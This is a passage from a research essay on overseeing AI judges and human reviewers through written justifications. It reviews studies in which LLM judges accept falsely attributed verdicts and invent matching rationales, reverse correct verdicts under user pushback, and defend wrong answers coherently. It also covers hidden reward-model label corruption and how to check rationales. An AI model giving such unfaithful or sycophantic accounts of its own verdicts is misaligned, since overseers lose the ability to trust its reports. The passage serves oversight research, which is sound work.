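Replacing the workers with LLM judges leaves the problem in place but changes where the errors come from. Wu had 15 models choose between responses in 200 pairs and give their reasons. In the next message, the user calmly attributed the opposite choice to the model and asked it to elaborate. In a separate condition, the user named the model's real choice but called the other response much better and told the model to reconsider.

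Nine of the models accepted the calm false attribution in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%. Models gave in far more often to open disagreement, at a median rate of 91.4% among the 13 for which the comparison was valid.

In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 corrected 99 of 100 false attributions and accepted the other one. In that case, it had chosen response B for steering the user towards practical steps and had criticized response A as unhelpful and repetitive. After the experimenter referred to A as its choice, the model praised A as focused and clear and criticized B for introducing a confusing tangent. An overseer who saw only the later rationale would have no reason to doubt it.

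The crowd workers had to remember their choice, but the models' first answers were still in the conversation. To find out what the models relied on, Wu repeated the test with first answers that contained only a label and no reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of false attributions rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but only four of the 15 models showed a statistically significant rise. Six corrected nearly all the false attributions either way, and one showed the opposite pattern. Wu's conclusion that detection depends on shallow text matching therefore fits a minority of the models. Even DeepSeek-R1 could have checked the attribution against its earlier label, but it accepted the false claim in about half of the cases.

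Giving in to disagreement is a different failure. Changing a verdict can be correct, since the user may be right, but a judge that does so nine times in ten when someone disagrees cannot give that person an independent opinion.

An auditor who asks a judge to explain a stored verdict should leave personal opinions out of the request and include the judge's full original output. If the auditor starts a new session and supplies only the verdict, the judge has nothing to check it against, so the auditor has to confirm in the logs that the judge gave that verdict.

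Wu also reports that models accepted false attributions more readily when their preference was weak. But Wu counted a preference as weak whenever it disagreed with the human label, which measures agreement with people rather than strength. The probabilities a judge assigns to the two labels would measure strength better.

### How wrong labels escape notice in training

The remaining experiment concerns what happens when wrong labels reach a reward model. Wu trained two models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF after swapping a random share of the preferences. The strength of what a model had learned was its average margin on test pairs with unswapped labels:

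margin = r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response)

The smaller model's margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model scores the preferred response higher, barely changed. With 30% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 4.5 points.

A short calculation explains the difference. Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability p, and a fault swaps a share s of the labels. The training data then show a preference for A with probability

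p′ = (1 − s) · p + s · (1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2s) · (p − ½)

As long as s is below ½, p′ stays on the same side of ½ as p. A reward model that fits the data perfectly still scores A above B, so its accuracy does not change. But the gap between the two scores, log[p′ / (1 − p′)], shrinks. The table shows this calculation for p = 0.8, along with the fall in accuracy that Wu measured for the smaller model.

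| Labels swapped | p′ | Score gap in a perfect fit | Measured fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 1.39 | |
| 10% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.49 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 17.4 points |

A smaller gap would do no harm if the ranking stayed the same, but models learn from limited data, and a weaker signal leaves more room for chance and shortcuts. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped.

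An operator who watches only accuracy would also miss changes that cancel out. With 10% of labels swapped, the model reversed 11.3% of the clean model's preferences, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. So about 6.1% of the test pairs went from right to wrong, and about 5.2% went from wrong to right.

Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the model trained on clean labels. With half of the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. The corrupted models' own scores still rose as the number of candidates grew. This happens with any scoring rule, since the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two, so the rise is not evidence of improvement.

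These experiments show that an operator could have a serious labelling fault that does not appear in the accuracy figures. They do not show that real reward models have lost half of their signal, because nobody has measured how many labels go wrong in the way the swaps imitate, and production reward models are usually much larger than the two that Wu trained. Statistical tests can detect even 10% corruption, but they require either retraining the model several times or a reference model known to be clean. Justifications require neither, and they give the operator evidence about individual labels.

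### Announcing the requirement before the decision

Asking reviewers for reasons can also change their verdicts. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability, the pressure to justify one's judgments to others, reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. In his view, accountability helps only when people expect, before they decide, that they will answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

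Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, summarize several experiments of this kind. In a legal decision task, people who knew they would have to justify their conclusions remembered the evidence better and no longer gave undue weight to what they had read first. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed participants how real people had answered 16 items from a personality test. Participants who expected to justify their predictions about these people were more accurate and more realistic in their confidence. The researchers' explanation is that people who expect questions from an unknown audience look for objections in advance, and so pay more attention to evidence that does not fit.

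Expecting to justify a decision can improve it only while the decision is still open. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) describes three responses to accountability. Uncommitted people who know what the audience thinks tend to adopt its view, because this takes the least effort (conformity). If they don't know, they think in more complex ways (complexity). People who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending their position (bolstering). A review form that reveals the need for a justification only after the reviewer has given a verdict encourages bolstering, and the request comes too late to improve the verdict.

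Telling people in advance that they will have to justify a judgment can also make the judgment worse. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 students to predict a student's grades or to estimate how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser. Some received only useful facts, such as that the student studied 31 hours a week. Others also learned details such as that he played tennis a few times a month or that his friends considered him honest. At least 80% of a separate group had rated these details as worthless for the prediction. The details made predictions less extreme, and the effect was stronger among people who expected to justify themselves. Those people also made more use of additional relevant facts, so accountability led them to use more information without making them better at judging which of it mattered.

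Everyone in that experiment wrote down their thoughts before predicting, whether or not they expected to justify themselves, so the difference came from the expectation, not the writing. An operator who adds a text box to a form but never has anyone read reviewers' answers may not get the same effect.

Reviewers of AI output also see irrelevant details, such as a label naming the author. An operator who tells reviewers in advance that they must give reasons should therefore hide such labels and list the criteria that count. The participants in these experiments were mostly students who made a few judgments each, so it is uncertain how much, if at all, advance notice would help people who label hundreds of responses. An operator can measure the effect by giving notice to a random half of the reviewers and comparing both halves' judgments with expert labels.

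Telling reviewers in advance that they will have to explain their verdicts does not replace checking the records. Johansson and colleagues told their participants beforehand that they would have to explain some of their choices, and the participants still did not report most of the swaps.

### Comparing each justification with its label

These findings suggest a procedure for collecting reasons from human reviewers:

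1. Before reviewers see any cases, tell them that they will have to justify some of their verdicts to a knowledgeable person. Do not reveal that person's views or other reviewers' verdicts.
2. Keep both responses on the screen while reviewers write, and ask for a specific feature that one response has and the other lacks. More than a third of the justifications that Wu collected were too vague to check.
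3. Show the recorded verdict only after the reviewer has finished writing, and include a button for reporting that it is wrong.
4. Give the justification and both responses to a checker who cannot see the label. Ask which response the justification favours, and allow "cannot tell" as an answer.
5. If the checker's answer contradicts the label, ask the reviewer to judge the case again without mentioning which record is in doubt.

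The checker can be a person or a language model. A contradiction between the label and the written reason doesn't show which one is wrong, because a reviewer may choose correctly and then mix up the two responses when writing the reason. Flags are less useful when correct labels often come with mismatched reasons.

The operator can test the checker without deceiving any reviewers, by swapping the labels on a sample of stored cases and counting how many it flags. This test will overstate how well the checker detects a fault that shows reviewers the wrong response, because the reviewers in the stored cases wrote about the response they had chosen. When the wrong response is on the screen, some reviewers will describe that one instead, as happened in 42 of the justifications in Wu's experiment, and the checker will not flag those cases.

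## Using reasons to find wrong verdicts

An explanation that contradicts its verdict can reveal an error in the records, but most wrong verdicts come with explanations that match them. To find those verdicts, an overseer has to ask separately whether the explanation describes what produced the verdict and whether the verdict is right.

Suppose an LLM judge always picks the longer of two answers. A user asks when the Suez Canal opened, and the judge picks answer A because it is longer. The canal opened in 1869, ten years after construction began.

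| Rationale | A gives 1869, B gives 1859 | A gives 1859, B gives 1869 |
|---|---|---|
| "A is the longer answer" | Faithful, verdict right | Faithful, verdict wrong |
| "A gives the correct year" | Unfaithful, verdict right | Unfaithful, verdict wrong |

The statement about length is true in both cases, so checking it doesn't help tell the right verdict from the wrong one, although the statement does show that the judge's method is bad. The statement about the year is unfaithful in both cases, because the year played no part in the choice, but anyone who looks up the date will find the statement true in one case and false in the other. The unfaithful rationale is therefore more useful for catching a single error.

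Judges often reach the right verdict without naming the error that justifies it. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven judges choose between a correct answer and a version with one planted error. They then checked whether the rationales for right verdicts on hard pairs named the error. The share that did ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The samples were evidently small, since the 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11% to 78%. The checking model also overlooked some rationales that named the error, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher.

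### Describing a judge and justifying its verdict

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue on philosophical grounds that description and justification should be kept separate. They write f for the process in the world that a scientist wants to understand, h for a model trained to predict its outcomes, and g for an explanation computed from the model. Faithfulness compares g with h. Reliability compares the predictions of h with the outcomes of f. Neither comparison involves the inner workings of f, so even perfect scores on both would not show that h works the way f does. To draw that conclusion, a scientist needs further evidence, such as an experiment or an established theory.

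Part of this also applies to judges. Faithfulness depends only on the judge and its rationale, so a perfectly faithful rationale cannot by itself show that the verdict is right. Oh and Jin also grant that a model's good record can justify believing a new prediction without any explanation of how the model made it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) likewise treats justification as a matter of the whole model, which experts have to establish by validating and monitoring the model.

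If a judge is right in 92% of cases, an overseer has reason to accept any one of its verdicts, but can't tell from that figure which verdicts are more likely to be wrong. A rationale can help with this if it contains something the overseer can check.

The gap between description and justification is also easier to close for judges than for scientific models, because the operator of a guard classifier has usually written down what counts as unsafe, whereas a researcher studying a disease does not know its causes in advance. Suppose a guard flags a prompt and gives as its reason that the user wants to pick a neighbour's lock. The label is justified if that reason is true and the policy forbids helping burglars, even if the guard actually reacted to some other word in the prompt. Faithfulness still matters for later prompts, because the guard may wrongly flag one that contains the same word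 but does not ask about picking a lock.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a similar distinction for language models that explain human choices. Predicting a choice, writing a plausible reason for it and explaining why it occurred need different evidence. Wang recommends asking whether a weaker system would pass the same test, such as one that is told the outcome and then writes reasons for it. An overseer can apply this idea by asking another model to defend the opposite verdict. If that defence is just as convincing, the persuasiveness of the original explanation is no evidence that its verdict is right.

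### Four signs of a wrong verdict

A rationale can contain four kinds of evidence that something has gone wrong.

| Sign | How to check | Cost | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cited passage is absent | Search the input or the policy for the quoted words | Almost nothing, since software can do it for every case | Passages that exist but are irrelevant |
| The reasons support another label | Ask a reader who cannot see the label which one they support | One short reading | Wrong verdicts with a matching defence |
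| The conclusion does not follow | Compare the premises with the verdict | One careful reading | Valid arguments from false premises |
| A factual claim is false | Count, calculate or look it up | Low for claims about the text, often high for claims about the world | Verdicts that turn on taste or on the weight given to each criterion |

Looking up citations is worth automating first. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that three models all failed the written part of the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public contracts. The examiners found references to provisions that do not exist, including an invented Article 514(4), and to real provisions that had nothing to do with the case. A program with the text of the law could have caught the invented article, but not the irrelevant citations.

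Claims about the text under review are nearly as easy to check. A program can count the characters in an advertisement or confirm that an answer mentions a name. The overseer may need an expert to check claims about the world, and this can take more work than judging the case again.

### How well the signs separate right from wrong

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, measured two of these signs in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. They wrote short passages of invented facts, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and mixed in distracting facts. The model had to say who hangs out with a student and then explain its answer with two sentences from the passage. A program checked whether the passage contained both sentences and whether the answer followed from them.

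The researchers also used harder questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They added misleading paragraphs and judged the explanations by hand. Each task had 250 questions. The published percentages imply the following counts for explanations written after the answer.

| Task | Sign | Wrong answers with the sign | Right answers with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Explanation not supported by the passage | 104 of 113 | 17 of 137 |
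| Invented facts | Answer does not follow from the explanation | 9 of 113 | 3 of 137 |
| HotpotQA | Explanation not supported by the paragraphs | 68 of 115 | 9 of 135 |
| HotpotQA | Answer does not follow from the explanation | 39 of 115 | 6 of 135 |

On both tasks, comparing the explanation with the source exposed far more errors than checking its logic. The result for the invented facts follows partly from the design. An answer that follows from two sentences in the passage has to be right, so the two checks together must expose every wrong answer, and the counts do add up to 113. Few verdicts on AI output follow from the facts in this way. For example, two judges can agree on every fact about a pair of stories and still prefer different ones.

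Ye and Durrett put the check to use by rejecting any answer whose explanation cited an absent sentence and moving to the model's next candidate. Accuracy on the invented facts rose from 52.4% to 74.8%. For ordinary text, where exact matching is too strict, they scored each explanation by the share of its words that also occur in the source:

overlap = |E ∩ P| / |E|

Here E is the set of words in the explanation and P is the set of words in the source. For the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, the weight given to this score was learned from 128 labelled examples. Accuracy was 65.4% with the model's own probabilities alone and 68.5% when the score was added. The gain is small, but a program can compute the score in a fraction of a second.

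### False claims that the model can recognize

A model can sometimes identify a false claim that it wrote. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer in one step. Both models opened with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, and often defended a wrong answer with a false claim. For example, GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9,685.

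The researchers then gave each claim to the same model in a new session, without the original answer. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. They attribute the false claims to a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written, even when it has the information to identify a claim as false.

These models are now far out of date, and the researchers chose questions where the defence of a wrong answer would be easy to check. They also report results only for false claims. A model that answered "no" to every question would have scored 100%, so the figures do not show how many true claims the method would reject. An overseer can still use the method by extracting one claim and asking about it in a new session, without including the verdict. Before relying on the method, the overseer needs to test it on some true claims too.

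### Coherent defences of wrong verdicts

Wrong answers often follow from the reasoning given for them. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage that looked important. When the models were asked to explain their answers, the passage cut the share of correct final answers from 62.2% to 49.1%, but the share of responses whose answer followed from the reasoning shown fell only from 85.9% to 84.6%.

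Those last two figures cover right and wrong answers together, so they do not directly give the coherence of the wrong ones. A lower limit is easy to work out. With the misleading passage, 50.9% of responses were wrong and 15.4% were incoherent. Even if every incoherent response was also wrong, the coherent share of wrong answers was at least

(50.9 − 15.4) / 50.9 ≈ 70%

A check for coherence would therefore have caught at most about 30% of the errors.

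This did not test explanations written after a model had committed to an answer. Seventeen of the models produced hidden reasoning before their visible response, and the prompt did not require any model to put its answer first. In many cases the misleading passage probably disrupted the reasoning, which then led to the wrong answer. A model that answers first and then defends its answer could be either more or less coherent than these models were.

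Akimitsu concludes that such errors have to be detected from outside the response, with a verified answer, an independent solver or an altered version of the problem, but the evidence does not quite establish that. The share of responses with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, almost as much as accuracy did, so the faults were present in the text. But the model that graded the reasoning had a worked solution, and an overseer who has one does not need the explanation. The study did not test whether a careful reader without a worked solution could find the faulty step.

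Judges show the same pattern. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had 12 judges compare pairs of answers in seven languages, and in some conditions the judges wrote a rationale before each verdict. Human readers then saw a sample of the rationales, without the questions or answers, and named the verdict each one supported. When the judge's verdict was wrong, readers named that verdict for 87% of rationales and the correct one for 2%. Most of the remaining 11% were too unclear to classify. An overseer who looked only for rationales that supported the other verdict would have found about one in fifty of the wrong verdicts.

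"Wrong" here means that the judge disagreed with one human annotator, whose label a colleague then reviewed. Some of these disagreements are probably reasonable, especially about which answer sounds more natural, and a coherent defence of a reasonable verdict is not a failure. Still, by an automatic measure, rationales for right verdicts covered more of the points in the annotator's own reasons (36% to 39%) than rationales for wrong verdicts did (21% to 23%). An overseer can use this difference only where human reasons already exist, such as on a sample set aside for auditing.

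### Explanations given after the truth is known

An overseer might also ask a model to explain a known error, and treat a frank, specific answer as a sign of good judgment. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) tested six models on three handwritten answers to the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were 17, 28 and 45, and the youngest wrote the most formal answer. The models matched each answer to an age and gender. In most sessions, Lee then told them the correct matches and asked them to explain their choices.

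| Model | Correct matches, no background given | Average stated confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate and most confident of the six models, on a task where guessing would give 33% accuracy. Yet its explanations referred to stereotyping far more often than any other model's. Lee takes this to mean that a model can judge badly even if it describes its own mistakes well.

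The study has only three items, all on one topic and in one language, and the oldest and youngest writers both did not fit the stereotype. Because its 1,075 usable sessions all use those three texts, they show fairly precisely how six models treated them, but not how the same models would treat a fourth. For this reason, Lee presents the work as a case study. The count of explanations also comes from a search for a word stem, which does not separate a model that blames itself from one that uses the word in another way. Models that are often wrong also have more errors to explain, although GPT-4o was wrong about as often as DeepSeek V4 and hardly mentioned stereotypes.

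Overseers could not have used these explanations to catch wrong verdicts, because the models wrote them after learning the right answers. The models' stated confidence would not have helped much either, since three of the six models were more confident on average when they were wrong.

### How many errors a check finds

The value of a check on rationales depends on the share of wrong verdicts it flags and the share of right verdicts it flags by mistake. In an invented example, a judge returns 1,000 verdicts, 80 of them wrong, and a check flags 40% of the wrong verdicts and 10% of the right ones.

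| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Right verdicts | 92 | 828 | 920 |
| Total | 124 | 876 | 1,000 |

Only 32 of the 124 flags (26%) are correct, and the check misses 48 errors. The check is still useful if people can review 124 cases. A random sample of that size would contain about ten errors, so reviewing the flagged cases finds about three times as many.

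The flags do not justify changing any verdicts automatically. With only two possible labels, reversing all 124 flagged verdicts would correct 32 and make 92 correct ones wrong, raising the number of errors from 80 to 140. The lack of a flag is also only weak evidence that a verdict is right, since 5.5% of the unflagged verdicts are wrong, compared with 8% of all verdicts.

Write e for the share of verdicts that are wrong, s for the share of wrong verdicts flagged, and a for the share of right verdicts flagged. The share of flags that are correct is

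e · s / [e · s + (1 − e) · a]

This share depends heavily on e, so results from difficult test sets look better than an operator's own results will. In Ye and Durrett's experiment with invented facts, 45% of the answers were wrong, and 86% of the flags for unsupported explanations were correct. If the same check still flagged 92% of wrong verdicts and 12% of right ones, it would find 74 of the 80 errors in the 1,000 verdicts above, but it would also flag 114 right verdicts, and only 39% of its flags would be correct. With the HotpotQA rates (59% and 7%), it would find 47 errors and flag 61 right verdicts.

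Operators have to measure s and a on their own cases. Reviewing only the flagged verdicts shows how many flags are correct, but not how many errors the check missed. To find the missed errors, people have to label a large random sample that includes unflagged verdicts. In a sample of 500 verdicts with an 8% error rate, about 40 are wrong. If the check flagged 16 of those 40, s could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 55%.

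### Using a model to read the reasons

An operator with thousands of rationales will probably have another model read them, and the results will depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three LLM judges rated explanations that 20 models had given for denied requests. When asked whether an explanation's reasons were true, the judges passed nearly everything, and their ratings barely tracked fidelity, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.56 where 0.5 is chance. They also rated whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed, and one judge separated explanations that passed this test from those that failed it with an AUC of 0.97. The researchers could tell which judges were good enough only because they had an exact way to check the outcome.

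A checker that resembles the original judge tends to share its mistakes. When one of the five best judges tested by Mikhailov and colleagues was wrong, another was also wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time. In 8.9% of cases, all five agreed on a verdict that the human annotator had rejected.

Operators who can read a judge's activations can flag verdicts without relying on its stated reasons. The probes that Mukherjee and Sitaram trained on human labels can also flag verdicts that are likely to be wrong. But reading the activations gave no advantage on two tasks where the judge scored a single answer against a rubric. The method seems to help most when a surface feature, such as length, affects the verdict even though the judge has better information.

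### What people do with reasons

The calculation above assumes that people who read a rationale check it, but a persuasive rationale can discourage them from doing so. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied people who made decisions with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Such explanations lower the rates at which readers flag both right and wrong verdicts.

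In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues found the same weakness in fact-checking. Eighty crowd workers used either a language model's explanations or search results to decide whether claims were true. Those who read explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing arguments for both sides reduced this over-reliance but did not make people significantly more accurate than search results did.

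More recent experiments had similar results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 308 people in which explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contained an inconsistency. People can therefore notice some of the signs of error listed earlier, but the evidence from judges suggests that many wrong verdicts come with no visible inconsistency. In Hong and Roth's 2026 study, in which volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, explanations raised the volunteers' confidence much more than their accuracy.

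*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a general account of such results. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer, that describing the system's reasoning is not enough, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification, however good the explanation.

On this account, an operator can help reviewers by changing what they see first. Before it shows the judge's argument, a review screen can show the quoted passage beside its place in the original text, or state that the software could not find it. It can also list each factual claim separately, with a box to mark it true, false or unchecked. When the verdict is that one story is more moving than another, the screen has nothing comparable to show, and reviewers will probably do better to read both stories and record their own choice before they see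 the judge's reasons.

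## Using reasons to correct wrong verdicts

When a verdict is flagged as suspect, an overseer can seek a better one by asking the same system to reconsider with its verdict and reasons in view, giving it the case again in a fresh context, or giving the case to a second judge. These steps change one verdict at a time. After reading many rationales, the overseer can also change the rubric or the training data, which affects every later verdict.

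### Counting repairs and new errors

A second look can overturn right verdicts as well as correct wrong ones. As an invented example, suppose a judge returns 900 right verdicts and 100 wrong ones, and a second look corrects 30% of the wrong verdicts and overturns 5% of the right ones. This corrects 30 errors but introduces 45, so the total rises by 15. The total rises even though a wrong verdict is six times as likely to be corrected as a right one is to be overturned, because there are nine times as many right verdicts.

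The result changes if the overseer re-judges only flagged cases. The table shows results for a hypothetical check that flags 40% of wrong verdicts and 10% of right ones, assuming a second look works as well on flagged cases as on others.

| | Re-judge all 1,000 | Re-judge the 130 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts fixed | 30 of 100 | 12 of 40 |
| Right verdicts broken | 45 of 900 | 4.5 of 90 |
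| Net change in right verdicts | −15 | +7.5 |

Write f for the share of wrong verdicts that the second look fixes, b for the share of right verdicts that it breaks, and A for the share of the re-judged verdicts that were right at first. The second look reduces errors only if

A < f / (f + b)

If a second look fixes 30% of wrong verdicts (f) and breaks 5% of right ones (b), it raises accuracy only when fewer than about 86% of the verdicts are already right. It would therefore lower accuracy on the full set, where 90% are right, and raise it on the flagged set, where 69% are. Flagged right verdicts are probably closer calls than the rest, and so easier to break, but the overseer would still gain unless the second look broke more than 13% of them.

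Published rates use different denominators. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) measures both kinds of change as shares of all answers. By that measure, the 30% and 5% above would become 3% and 4.5%.

### Asking the same system to reconsider

Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises its answer without outside feedback. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning this way and sometimes did worse after trying.

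Later results are more favourable but uneven. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports results for Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer. Averaged over several models, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 81.8% on mathematics problems, but only from 80.0% to 81.1% on commonsense questions.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions, criticize their answers and revise them. The table covers difficult multiple-choice reasoning problems, which resemble judging in that the model picks from fixed options. It gives the rates f and b, calculated from the published figures, which are shares of all answers.

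| Model | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed (f) | Right answers broken (b) | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 27.8% | 11.8% | 35.1% | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 19.6% | 37.9% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0% | 11.5% | 8.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.0% | 26.7% | 23.2% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 25.0% | 3.5% | 85.1% |

Only the gains for DeepSeek and Flash Lite were statistically significant. Gemini 3 Pro changed few right answers to wrong ones, yet a judge that started at 90% accuracy and changed answers at the same rates would end up with about six fewer correct verdicts per thousand. Lee cites a 2026 finding that weaker models fix their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, but these five models don't show that pattern.

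Reconsideration worked best when the model could check its answer. On logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify, no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong, and four of the five gained at least 14 points. The fifth had little room to improve. A judge is therefore more likely to benefit from reconsidering whether an answer gives the right year than which of two stories is more moving.

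Direct evidence on judges is discouraging, though it comes from older models. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), six models reviewed their own first verdicts, and performance fell for nearly every combination of model and prompt. GPT-4o's F1 score fell by only 0.01.

### Neutral requests and challenges

An overseer's request may reveal that they suspect an error, and judges often change their verdicts just because someone disagrees. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini compare 100 pairs of answers. The verdicts hardly changed after a neutral request to reconsider. When the request favoured the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts reversed, and 64% of these reversals were harmful. The new justifications often had little in common with the old ones, so they did not explain what had been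 wrong with the first verdict.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine newer judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, mostly on safety, toxicity and the detection of AI-written text. The researchers chose borderline cases, which makes verdicts change more often. Repeating the question or making trivial changes to the prompt changed 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Scripted challenges changed far more, and 56% to 63% of those changes moved away from the correct label.

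The judges may still have been more likely to change a verdict when it was wrong. If 80% of the first verdicts were right and 60% of the changes were harmful, a wrong verdict would be almost three times as likely to change as a right one. The challenges would still do net harm, because far more of the first verdicts were right. An overseer should therefore word the request neutrally.

### Replaying the first answer

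Even a neutral request normally leaves the first answer in the conversation. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, published in October, measured how this affects a model that then receives advice. The experiment used Qwen3.5-27B and four-option exam questions:

1. Ni tested the model seven times on each question and selected 100 questions that it had answered correctly three to five times.
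2. The model answered each of these again, under three orderings of the options, with a few sentences of reasoning. Ni recorded the text.
3. In a new run, the model saw the question with nothing after it, with its recorded text replayed as its own previous turn, or with the same text quoted as another participant's solution.
4. One sentence of advice followed, attributed to another participant. It named either a wrong option or the right one. Some runs added an argument for the named option, and control runs left out the advice.

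The first table covers questions that the model had first answered correctly, and the percentages are the share it then got wrong.

| Before the advice | No advice | Wrong advice | Wrong advice with a false argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.2% | 27.6% | 40.2% |
| Own first answer | 2.1% | 1.9% | 20.5% |
| Same text, quoted as another's | 0.0% | 1.0% | 16.1% |

The second covers questions that the model had first answered wrongly, and the percentages are the share it then got right.

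| Before the advice | No advice | Correct advice | Correct advice with a true explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.4% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| Own first answer | 8.5% | 23.3% | 71.4% |
| Same text, quoted as another's | 15.7% | 44.8% | 80.0% |

Replaying the first answer almost eliminated the harm from wrong advice but also prevented most corrections. Some of the gap between 80.2% and 23.3% exists without any advice, but the replay still reduced corrections by 40 percentage points after Ni subtracted the no-advice rates. When a true explanation came with the advice, the remaining reduction was small enough to be due to chance.

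The experiment tested only one model, and it used exam questions rather than verdicts. Another model audited the answer key and rejected it for 21 of the 100 questions, and the replay protected correct answers less on the other 79. Training a model to stand firm may involve a similar trade-off. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing a model's tendency to give up right answers under pressure without evidence can weaken its ability to correct wrong answers when evidence arrives.

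An overseer who knows what the judge missed should state it and explain why it matters. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) supports this with evidence from a model playing puzzle games. At points where the model had gone wrong, a note stating the fact it had missed made it more likely to take the same next step as a successful run, while advice to check its work did not. But a package that included such notes brought no detectable gain across whole games, so correcting one step may not improve the final result.

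### Asking again in a fresh context

In a fresh context, the model can't see the first answer. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) shows that earlier text can interfere with a model's use of the evidence. When the researchers swapped an image after a model had written about it, performance fell by 20% to 55%. The new images were about as easy for the models as the originals when shown on their own.

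Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared how often models corrected the same error in their own reply and in a user's message. The study defines the blind spot as

1 − (share corrected in own reply) / (share corrected in user's message)

A model that corrects 60% of errors in a user's message but only 21% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. For planted errors, the blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before answering. When the models had made errors themselves and failed to correct them, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of those errors once they were presented as the user's.

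The evidence on complete reviews is also mixed. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 looked for 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Its F1 was 28.6% in a fresh session and 21.7% when it reviewed the work a second time in the original session. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and its difference from the fresh session could be chance. Song first reported that the fresh session also clearly beat the single review, but narrowed the claim after excluding a run with unverifiable records.

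The low rates of change in *Jagged Judges* suggest that repeating the same prompt in a fresh context will usually return the same verdict, so the overseer gets more from changing the task. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists ways a model can find errors in its own work: checking one claim at a time, comparing several attempts that disagree, looking up evidence the first attempt left out, and following checks that people wrote after earlier failures.

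### Giving the case to a second judge

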